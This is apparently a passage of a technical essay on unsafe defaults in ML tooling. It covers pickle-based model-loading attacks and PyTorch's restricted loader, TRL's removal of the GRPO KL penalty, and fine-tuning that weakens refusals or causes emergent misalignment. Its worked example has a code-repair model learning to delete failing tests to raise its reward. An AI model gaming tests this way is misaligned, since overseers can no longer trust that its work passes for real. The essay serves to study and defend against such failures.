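        return (print, ("This ran when you opened the file",))
```

The `__reduce__` method specifies how to rebuild the object. If the programmer saves a Greeting, the file will contain an instruction to call `print`, and anyone who opens the file will see the sentence on their screen. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs system commands. The rest of the file can still contain a working model, so the victim may not notice the attack.

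*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this back to 2011. Attackers do use it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found 91 malicious models in three months on Hugging Face, which hosts about two million models.

One remedy is to keep the format but restrict what a file can do. PyTorch's restricted loader, which a developer selects with `weights_only=True`, accepts only a few types, such as numbers, text, lists and the arrays that hold a model's weights. If a file calls for anything else, including `print`, the loader stops with an error.

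Files in Hugging Face's safetensors format contain no instructions. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes a file as starting with the length of its header. The header then lists the name and data type of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. But the file can't include the model's design, so the user has to get the code for that elsewhere.

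Both measures protect the developer's computer and have no effect on how the model behaves. A model that gives dangerous medical advice will give the same advice when loaded from a safetensors file. The evidence on how developers react when a default changes may still apply to alignment tools.

### From an option to the default

PyTorch's developers added the restricted loader in 2022 but left it off by default. The original change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, also let an organisation force restricted loading in all its programs with a single environment variable. From version 2.4, anyone who loaded a file without choosing a mode saw a warning that the default would change.

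Some projects acted on the warning before the change. *Add explicit parameters for torch.load (#6751)* made the choice of mode explicit in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. Choosing either mode explicitly stops the warning, so the number of projects that responded to it wouldn't show how many became safer.

On 4 November 2024, mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, that restricted loading would be the default from version 2.6. The post cited a recent incident in which an intern at ByteDance had attacked a large training cluster, partly by hiding code in saved models. It claimed only that the change should "incrementally improve the safety" of loading. According to the post, files of plain weights would load as before, but files that stored a whole model object would fail, and some other contents, such as arrays from the numerical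 library NumPy, would need explicit permission. Version 2.6 came out on 29 January 2025, according to the newsletter Weekly Project News.

### What broke and how projects responded

Kellas and colleagues provide the best estimate of the breakage. They tried to trace the files in the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories in their survey that offered models only in pickle form, and succeeded for 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class that the restricted loader refuses. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

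Only 36 functions and classes accounted for all the refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy. PyTorch's maintainers could probably have prevented much of the breakage by permitting more types, but each addition would also have given attackers more to exploit.

A developer whose file fails to load sees an error message with two suggestions, which ahmetozer27, in *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, reproduces. One is to load the file again with the old behaviour:

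```python
torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=False)
```

According to the message, lifting the restriction will probably work but can run arbitrary code, so the developer should do it only with a file from a trusted source. The alternative is to keep the restriction and permit the missing types. PyTorch tells developers to check the code of each type before adding it to the list, and they may have to repeat this several times before the file loads. The message lists the quick, unprotected fix first, and a developer with a deadline has a reason to choose it.

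Many developers turned off the restricted mode by setting `weights_only=False`. On GitHub, vviitani-amd proposed adding this setting to fairseq, a Meta library, so that its code would work as before. In audiocraft, Meta's library for generating sound, aiknownc proposed adding it to every loading call except those in one file that already used the restricted mode. Another user, ahmetozer27, made the same kind of fix.

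The popular training library Lightning delayed the effect for some projects. It began following PyTorch's default in version 2.6.0. On 28 November 2025, ten months after PyTorch's change, developers at the European weather centre ECMWF and the maintainer of a project template responded to Lightning's change by restoring the old behaviour, according to the page for that change.

Other projects moved towards the safer mode. PyTorch Geometric, a library for network-structured data, had sometimes switched to unrestricted loading automatically. Its developers deprecated this fallback and told users to choose a mode explicitly. ONNX Runtime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints (#28097)* changed two of the project's own tools to prefer restricted loading.

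Nobody seems to have published a count of the projects that restored the old behaviour. The visible examples are a poor guide to how many did, because projects whose files still loaded had no reason to change anything. About 85% of the repositories that Kellas and colleagues traced contained nothing the restricted loader would reject, so many developers may have accepted the new default without noticing it.

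Restoring the old behaviour can be reasonable. A weather centre that loads models it trained itself, for example, faces little risk from them. The risk is greater when a library's developers write `weights_only=False` into their own code, because they then make the choice for everyone who uses the library, including people who load strangers' models. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, did this because their models need types the restricted loader blocks. One flair model has had over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its contents as suspicious, and to establish that it was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to read through the model's operations and flair's source code, which few users will do.

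Developers might have had less reason to turn off a more flexible restriction. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that analyses a library's source code to identify the functions its models need. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones, while PyTorch's restricted loader loaded about 22% fewer of the harmless models. But the researchers had to adjust some libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

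### When the safe mode wasn't safe

A developer using version 2.5.1 could have read PyTorch's warning, switched on restricted loading and still been vulnerable. A flaw made public in April 2025, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only=True`. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* credits Ji'an Zhou with finding it. In OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe and that people used it for that reason. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected.

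Version 2.6 contained the fix, so developers who upgraded got both the new default and a repaired loader. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a developer who had to stay on an old version tried to copy ten changes into it and ran into a series of errors. Someone replied that a fix for such an old version probably made no sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who load untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general!!"

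That is sound advice, but it leaves the restricted mode's purpose unclear. A developer who fully trusts a file has little need for the mode. It is most useful for files from strangers, but the advice in the reply was to avoid those files.

The new default had a serious flaw. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (January 2026) describes how a malicious file loaded in restricted mode could corrupt memory and potentially run code. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24747* lists all versions before 2.10.0 as affected, including those where restricted mode was already the default.

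The restriction is still useful despite these flaws. In ordinary pickle loading, any file can run code by design, and the malicious models that Kellas and colleagues collected all relied on this. To get past the restricted loader, an attacker needs a flaw in the victim's particular version. But the flaws show that the documentation overstated the mode's safety. PyTorch's developers added the mode's limitations to the documentation in October 2025, according to the history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. PyTorch's security policy for version 2.6, *SECURITY.md*, already recommended opening untrusted models inside a sandbox, and described safetensors as the safest format but the most limited.

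Keras, another library for building models, has a `safe_mode` option, but Digregorio and colleagues found several ways for a malicious file to run code despite it. In one case, Keras silently ignored the option when it opened a file in an older format. Google's security team replied that it would not treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary and called it "maybe a poor name", though Keras's developers fixed the problem. With permission, the researchers also uploaded test attacks to Hugging Face, which labeled two of them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their file format.

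Such names seem to reassure people. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people experienced in sharing models to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running certain lines of code. With Keras, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when `safe_mode` was on, and the number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. With PyTorch, `weights_only=True` raised average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number worried fell from 28 to 13.

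The sample was small, and the names weren't the only difference, since the researchers told participants that the PyTorch option required getting the model's code separately. Still, "weights only" describes what the loader accepts, which is easier to guarantee than safety.

### Safetensors and code from model repositories

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 and made switching easy. Anyone can enter the address of a public PyTorch model into its conversion tool, which creates a safetensors copy and proposes it to the model's owner. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and still active in 2024. They found 418 updates that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these came from owners accepting the tool's proposals. Almost all the owners (98.7%) also kept the old files.

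However, by August 2024 owners had accepted only 13.9% of all the tool's proposals and left 83.5% unanswered, though acceptance rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Many owners may never have asked for a conversion, since strangers can request one. Some who discussed the proposals wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and a few reported corrupted files or worse results. One developer who favoured the format cared more about loading speed than safety. As with Rust on Android, developers may adopt the safer option for a benefit unrelated to security.

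In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and about 21% offered only pickle files. The proportion with pickle files may have fallen since, because Hugging Face's own libraries now save models as safetensors by default, according to Pyrastra's personal blog post *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*.

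A safetensors file doesn't protect users from other code they run that comes with it. Some models have a new design that Hugging Face's standard software doesn't support, so their makers supply Python files with the weights. The software runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. They then have the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Most people can therefore leave the protection on without losing much, so it is easier to accept as a default than one that blocks a popular model. But the exceptions include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, and developers created thousands of repositories with custom code each month in early 2025, up from dozens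 a month in late 2022.

Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 online discussions about this option and a similar one. Many users thought `trust_remote_code`, despite its explicit name, only gave permission to load a model's metadata. Others confused it with the setting that selects which version of a model to download.

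## The KL penalty that reinforcement-learning trainers leave off

In 2025 the developers of TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, lowered the default strength of the KL penalty from 0.04 to zero in their trainer for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. A developer who wants to penalize a model for moving away from its earlier version now has to turn the penalty on. Loosening the default should not have broken scripts that relied on it, whereas some users' programs stopped working when PyTorch's maintainers made a default stricter.

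Leaving the KL penalty off looks like the kind of default that CISA criticizes. Whether the change made any model less safe depends on how much protection the old value gave, which in many realistic cases was probably very little.

### How GRPO works

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, where "policy" means the model in training. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it to improve a model's mathematics. Suppose a team wants a model to repair faulty code. For each task the model writes a group of attempts, eight by default in TRL, and a grader scores them. The trainer then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* defines the advantage of attempt i as

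```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)
```

Here r_i is the attempt's score, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four attempts pass with a score of 1 and four fail with 0, the passing attempts have an advantage of about 1 and the failing ones about −1. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the grader on that task.

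Training adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

```
J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t [ w_it · A_i − β · D_it ]
```

Here θ denotes the model's weights. The sums run over every token t (a word or part of a word) in every attempt i, and N is the total number of tokens. The factor w_it is the model's current probability of writing the token divided by a frozen copy of that probability, so it equals 1 before the update and rises if the update makes the token more likely. Increasing J therefore makes the tokens in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely.

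The last term is the KL penalty. D_it estimates how far the model has moved from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training began, and β scales the penalty. If x is the reference model's probability of writing a token divided by the current model's, then D_it = x − ln x − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the current model is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a token, D_it is about 1.4. The penalty is then 0.056 at β = 0.04 and 0.0014 at β = 0.001, compared with a typical advantage of about 1.

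GRPO also has a limit called clipping, which a developer might think gives the same protection as the KL penalty. Clipping compares the model with the version that generated the current batch of attempts, so the model can still move far from its starting point over many small updates. With TRL's default of one pass over each batch, clipping has no effect.

### From 0.04 to zero

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page for TRL version 0.14.0 gives β a default of 0.04. The default probably changed to zero between late April and 29 September 2025. In late April, Hugging Face still described the method without mentioning a zero default. Version 0.22.1 had the zero default, and a notice on Hugging Face's *Paper Index* indicates that the later version 0.23.0 was out by 29 September. The default was still zero in June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

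The zero KL coefficient was deliberate, unlike the zeros in Microsoft Word's settings file. Hugging Face says that several recent studies, such as *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, found the KL term inessential for training with GRPO, and that leaving it out had become common practice. A zero coefficient also saves memory and time, because the trainer doesn't have to load the reference model or run it on every attempt. For a model with 7 billion weights stored in two bytes each, the reference copy takes up another 14 GB, which a small team with one graphics card may not have.

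These are good reasons for people who train models on mathematics, which is largely what the studies did. A program can compare the model's answer with the known one, so there are few ways to score well without solving the problem, and the penalty mainly slows down learning that the developer wants. But the studies judged the penalty by how well the models performed, and it can matter for safety even when models perform well without it.

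The change was also easy to miss. A script that never mentioned β would have kept running after an upgrade, but without the penalty. TRL reports how far the model has moved from the reference model only if β is above zero, so the developer would have lost that measurement too. Some of the people affected may never have chosen TRL. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* reports 3 million downloads a month and says that other popular tools, including Unsloth and Axolotl, had built directly on TRL's trainers, so that a changed default spread to them at once.

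### What a given coefficient can hold back

The effect of β is easiest to see by asking where training would end if it continued until the model could gain nothing more. For a model that maximizes its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, the answer is a standard result:

```
π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)
```

π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model writes response y, r(y) is the response's score, and π*(y) is its probability after training. The formula gives only the proportions between the final probabilities, which must add up to 1. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, and a smaller β makes the growth steeper.

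Suppose the code-repair model starts out deleting the failing tests in 0.1% of its attempts. These attempts earn 0.1 more reward than the others, perhaps because the grader gives a small bonus for tests that finish quickly. With the KL penalty on at β = 0.04, the odds of deleting the tests grow by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, and the exploit settles near 1.2% of attempts. With the penalty still on but β = 0.001, the factor is e^100, and practically every attempt ends up deleting the tests.

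Even a KL coefficient of β = 0.04 protects only against exploits that raise the reward slightly. Graders often give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so on a task the model can't otherwise solve, deleting the tests earns a full extra point. At β = 0.04, that multiplies the exploit's odds by e^25, and the model ends up using it almost every time. The team would need β = 0.4 to hold the exploit rate at 1.2%.

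A penalty that strong also limits how much the model learns useful skills, because it restrains skills and exploits alike. If the model initially uses a genuine repair technique in 10% of its attempts, and the technique earns one point more than the alternatives, training at β = 0.4 would raise its use to only about 58%. Without the penalty, its use could approach 100%.

The KL measurement could also miss a serious change in behavior. A model that deletes the tests once in a thousand attempts can shift to deleting them every time with a divergence from the reference model of only ln 1000, or about 6.9, on that task. Over an attempt of 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.007 per token, which the divergence from ordinary learning could easily hide.

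### Values in current libraries

Other developers' choices vary. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gives zero as the default, with the same explanation about memory and speed. EasyDeL, another training library, has kept 0.04. An example in Twinkle's *GRPO Loss* uses 0.01. Open-instruct, a collection of post-training code, uses a fixed 0.05, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

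Published training recipes also differ in whether they use the penalty. Hugging Face's current *Paper Index* lists β as 0.001 in the settings for reproducing DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, two reasoning models, and as zero in those for DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, three later variants of the method.

TRL's defaults are inconsistent. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* describes a similar method that also compares attempts within a group, but its penalty is on by default, at 0.05. The table applies the formula to each value for an exploit that initially appears in 0.1% of attempts.

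| β | Where it appears | Final share of an exploit worth 0.1 extra | Extra score at which an exploit reaches half of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | TRL's RLOO trainer, open-instruct | 0.7% | 0.35 |
| 0.04 | TRL's old GRPO default, EasyDeL | 1.2% | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | Twinkle's example | 96% | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2 recipes | nearly 100% | 0.007 |
| 0 | TRL's GRPO trainer, Unsloth | nearly 100% | any gain at all |

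These are endpoints, and real training usually stops earlier. If the model tries an exploit only once in a thousand attempts, a short run may never produce it, and then the trainer can't reinforce it. The table is more useful for comparing coefficients than for predicting what a particular model will do.

The figures also assume that the trainer uses the grader's scores unchanged. The RLOO trainer does this by default, but the GRPO trainer divides them by the group's standard deviation, which can weaken the penalty considerably. If ordinary passes and failures give a group a standard deviation of 0.5, the exploit's extra 0.1 becomes 0.2, and at β = 0.04 the exploit's share settles near 13% instead of 1.2%. If the other attempts all score the same, the standard deviation is so small that dividing by it turns the 0.1 into roughly 2, and the exploit would have taken over almost completely under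 the old default.

A developer who saw `beta=0.04` in her settings could reasonably have believed she had a safeguard. With the grader described here, she would have been running a reference model that gave her very little protection. PyTorch's restricted loader also had serious flaws, but it still blocked ordinary attacks, whereas a coefficient far too small for its grader may not block anything important.

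### Do KL penalties limit reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task, for example by deleting the tests. The best-known experiment on KL penalties and reward hacking comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which predates GRPO. They used a large reward model, a model that scores responses, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained language models to score well with the smaller models. As training went on, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose and then fell.

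At the same distance from the original model, the large reward model's scores were about the same with a KL penalty as without one. The penalty mostly had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be sensitive to their settings.

Stopping earlier still has some value for a developer who starts a run on Friday and looks at it on Monday. She could get a similar benefit without a reference model by saving copies of the model during the run and testing each one, but she would have to remember to do it.

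More recently, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) that keeping a model close to a reference can prevent reward hacking, but that KL divergence between the two models' choices of action is not the best measure of closeness. They prefer a measure that compares how often each model ends up in a given situation and penalizes large departures more heavily. It limited reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in four settings, including one with a language model. A trainer that offers only β, the weight on the KL penalty, doesn't let its users choose this other measure.

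Developers who run into reward hacking often change the grader instead of adding a KL penalty. Hugging Face describes a case from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason at length. The researchers penalized longer wrong answers less so that the model would keep exploring. The model began to produce long, repetitive text, and they responded by subtracting points for repeated phrases. This dealt with the exploit directly and left the model free to change in other ways, but the researchers had to notice the repetition first.

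A KL penalty also does little about a grader that is simply wrong, and even careful people write those. The first example in the documentation for TRL 0.14.0 was meant to reward responses of about 20 characters. Its scoring function was:

```python
def reward_len(completions, **kwargs):
    return [abs(20 - len(completion)) for completion in completions]
```

This reward function gives a 20-character response 0 points and a 500-character response 480, the opposite of what the comment above it described. Anyone who copied the example would have had the 0.04 KL penalty on by default, but it would hardly have slowed a model that gained hundreds of points by writing more. By late April 2025, somebody had added the missing minus sign.

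Another example still had a bug in June 2026. It labels its programming problems "code", but the scoring function checks for the label "coding", so as written it would never score any of them. The trainer ignores missing scores by design, because some graders apply only to some tasks.

### Choosing a better default

Restoring β to 0.04 would be simple, but nobody has established that 0.04 or any other value is safe. The right value depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β when the trainer doesn't rescale them. It also depends on how often the original model tries the exploit and how much the exploit raises the score, and a developer who knew those things would probably fix the grader instead. In this respect β is more like an encryption key, which has no safe default value, than like Android's encryption mode.

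The people who first trained language models with human feedback had a partial answer. As RLHF Book explains, they set a target distance from the reference model instead of a fixed β. After each step, their program raised β if the model had gone beyond the target and lowered it if the model was closer:

```
e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)
new β = β · (1 + K · e)
```

K controls how quickly β changes. If the target is 10, the measured divergence is 15 and K is 0.1, then e is capped at 0.2 and β goes up by 2%. The program repeats this until the penalty is strong enough, so the developer no longer has to match β to the scale of her scores. TRL had such a controller in version 0.11.4, but its developers later deleted it. Even with a target of 10, a model can adopt the test-deleting exploit completely, because it can do so at a divergence of only 6.9.

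TRL could also refuse to start until the developer chooses a value for β. But a developer in a hurry would probably copy 0.001 or zero from a published recipe, much as some of PyCrypto's users copied DES from online examples, and the model would be no safer.

A more promising approach would be to base the default on the grader instead of the training method. Currently, a developer who uses GRPO with a learned reward model gets no penalty, even though a language model can often learn to fool that kind of grader. A developer who uses RLOO with an exact check of mathematical answers gets a penalty coefficient of 0.05, despite needing it less. TRL's trainer accepts either a reward model or an ordinary function as the grader and can detect which one it has received, so it could leave the penalty off for functions and, for reward models, turn it on or at least print a warning. This would catch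 only some of the risky cases, because an ordinary function can also be easy to exploit, as the test-deleting example shows.

The trainer could also report how much protection the chosen coefficient gives. By the formula, an exploit with starting probability p reaches half of all attempts once it scores β · ln((1 − p)/p) more than the alternatives. For unscaled scores, TRL could calculate this at the start of a run and report that, at β = 0.001, an exploit that appears once in a thousand attempts can grow to half of them if it scores 0.007 points more than the alternatives. The calculation needs no extra memory, and it would make developers much less likely to mistake a penalty too weak to matter for an effective one.

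## Fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training

Even without a faulty grader, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples can undo some of the training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can easily miss this loss because the model usually gets better at its new task. For example, someone who builds an appointment assistant for a clinic has little reason to test whether it will help with fraud.

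### Harmless data in 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5, the most harmful score.

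| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues trained the models on the data for only one pass. For Llama 2, they used the officially recommended learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. A developer who followed these recommendations would therefore have had the same problem. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

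One suggested explanation for why fine-tuning weakens safety training is that the model forgets how to refuse because the new data never requires refusals. Another is that training the model to be helpful works directly against refusing.

Researchers have since found similar losses in newer models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the harmfulness scores of Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models rose substantially after one pass through Dolly, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate was 25 times the one Qi and colleagues used, though the method was LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights and usually needs a higher rate. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the problem in three models that process sound. In the worst case, the rate of harmful answers rose from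 single digits to 87%. The researchers had selected the training data for its closeness to harmful material, so a typical developer would probably see a much smaller rise.

These newer models are all fairly small and open, so they are better evidence about the models a small team might download than about the strongest hosted models of 2026.

### Gentler training settings

If the recommended settings cause part of the loss, a toolmaker could recommend better ones. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of the damage that other researchers had blamed on fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama 2 on the Dolly dataset with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of batches per update. With their ordinary settings, the model answered 16.0% of a set of harmful requests. With the best settings they found, it answered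 4.6%, and its score on a general test of usefulness rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On the Alpaca dataset, harmful answers fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but usefulness also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

The choice of training data also mattered. Even after training on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of instructions, the model answered almost none of the harmful requests. Kim and colleagues couldn't fully explain why.

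They think refusals depend on a narrower range of weights than general usefulness does. When they added random noise to the weights, the model lost its refusals well before it lost its usefulness. Large, erratic updates might do the same.

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view that fine-tuning a model to improve its capability inevitably makes it less safe, and they derive theoretical limits on the trade-off. Kim and colleagues' own results are consistent with both positions. Better settings removed most of the safety loss on simple harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts try to trick the model, the tuned Llama 2 still gave harmful answers 49% of the time, compared with 58% under the ordinary settings. Its score on complex but harmless prompts dropped from 80 to 75, and the two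 other models in that comparison lost five and nine points. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from the model being more reluctant to answer in general.

If gentler settings were the default, users wouldn't have to do anything. Training would take more computing time, because smaller updates need more passes through the data, and some of Kim and colleagues' gentler runs took five passes instead of one. Choosing the default is also hard. The highest learning rate they tried for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, was a fifth of the lowest they tried for Llama 2. A library would need a value for each model, and somebody would have to find those values by trial and error.

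LoRA is a more practical choice. In the same experiments, it reduced harmful answers from 16.0% to 3.7%, though the score on harmless prompts dropped to 73. Many developers already use LoRA because it saves memory, so they get this protection without seeking it. However, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that models often lose safety even with LoRA.

Kim and colleagues got their best overall results with a running average of the weights:

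```
average_t = η · average_(t−1) + (1 − η) · weights_t
```

With η = 0.25, harmful answers after training on Dolly fell to 2.7%, while usefulness was 4.33. The paper says the average keeps the original model's knowledge of safety. But under its formula, the original weights' share of the average is quartered at every step. After ten steps it is below one in a million, and the average is practically the same as the latest weights. The program may have mixed in the original weights in a way the formula omits. A library's developers would need to check this before copying the method.

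### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour that has nothing to do with refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. It also began to give harmful advice on everyday matters and to say that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

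*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for weaker ones. If this trend continues, tests on small models will understate the problem.

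The flaws in the code weren't enough to cause the effect. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class, training on the same answers didn't produce similar misalignment. Training on secure code didn't either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is malicious, and training on its answers may make the model more malicious in general.

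A careless developer is less likely to cause emergent misalignment than to weaken refusals. The data sets that produce it consist almost entirely of bad answers, and most of these data sets are at least partly synthetic. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. A few bad replies in a phone company's records probably wouldn't cause it.

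A team could weaken its model's safety training by accident. Suppose it has a cheap model write thousands of medical answers, then trains its own model on them without checking them. Training on bad medical advice has caused emergent misalignment. Training on examples of reward hacking has too, so a reinforcement-learning run that teaches a model to delete failing tests might also change how the model behaves outside programming.

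Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping training early would solve the problem of broader misalignment. They tested an open Qwen model every ten steps during training and found that it learned to write insecure code before the broader misalignment became visible, but its programming kept improving as the misalignment grew.

### Protections during training

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could apply a protection to every customer's training run. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several such protections on four data sets of subtly bad answers in code, law, medicine and security, and checks whether each one interferes with harmless tasks.

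One defence is to apply the KL penalty to fine-tuning. Two other methods deliberately push the model towards bad behaviour during training. In one, the trainer adds a "persona vector", a pattern of internal activity associated with evil answers. Because the vector already supplies the bad behaviour, training is less likely to build it into the weights. After training, the trainer removes the vector. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses a prompt that tells the model during training that it is "an evil, malicious assistant". This gives the bad answers an explanation, as in the experiment where the user asked for insecure code.

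The last method, interleaving, mixes ordinary helpful answers into the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues tried both random answers and answers they had selected with this score:

```
s = (L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε)
```

L_good measures how unlikely the original model finds an answer, and L_bad is the same measure averaged over several models that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. ε is a small constant that keeps very low values of L_good from dominating the ranking. A high score means a misaligned model would be unlikely to write the answer, so training on it should pull the model away from misalignment. The researchers removed refusals from the selection because these had led to incoherent answers.

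The first two columns of the table show results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four bad data sets. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers after training on harmless tasks.

| Protection | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Algebra with swapped symbols | Questions in Faroese | Mathematics with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
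| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| 5% random answers | 2.2% | 18.5% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected answers | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.1% | 40.3% | – |

Most of these figures come from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but the large failures are more informative. A model trained with the KL penalty learned nothing from the algebra task, which changed the meanings of symbols such as plus and minus. With the persona vector, reinforcement learning left the model far worse at mathematics than before training, when it got 66.3% right. A provider that applied either protection to everyone would make fine-tuning fail for some customers.

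Kaczér and colleagues therefore prefer the selected answers, which reduced misalignment by about 94% and didn't noticeably harm performance on the tasks they tried. But they tested mathematics only with random answers.

Their comparison also counts it as a success when the model learns the narrow task, even if that task is giving bad advice, because a method that blocks this may block useful learning too. After training on the bad medical data with the selected answers mixed in, the model gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, the same as with no protection. The team that failed to check its medical data would get a model that behaves well on most subjects but gives dangerous advice on medicine. The KL penalty lowered the rate of misaligned medical answers to 36%, which is still far too high, so developers need to check their data whatever settings the trainer offers.

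### Adding examples or staying close

Mixing in examples is the better default of the two. The toolmaker can supply the examples, so the user has nothing to do, and adding 5% more data means about 5% more training. Selecting the examples requires somebody to deliberately misalign several models and use them to score a large collection of answers, but the toolmaker could do this once for each supported model.

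But the right examples depend on the problem. Kaczér and colleagues used helpful answers to harmless questions to prevent emergent misalignment. Qi and colleagues tried to preserve refusals by adding harmful requests answered with refusals. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 250 of these examples lowered the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues had more success with Llama 2, where their mixture lowered the rate from 16.0% to 4.8% on Dolly and from 18.5% to 9.8% on Alpaca, with little loss of usefulness. A default that covers both problems would probably need both kinds of example, and the refusals might bring back some of the incoherence that Kaczér and colleagues removed.

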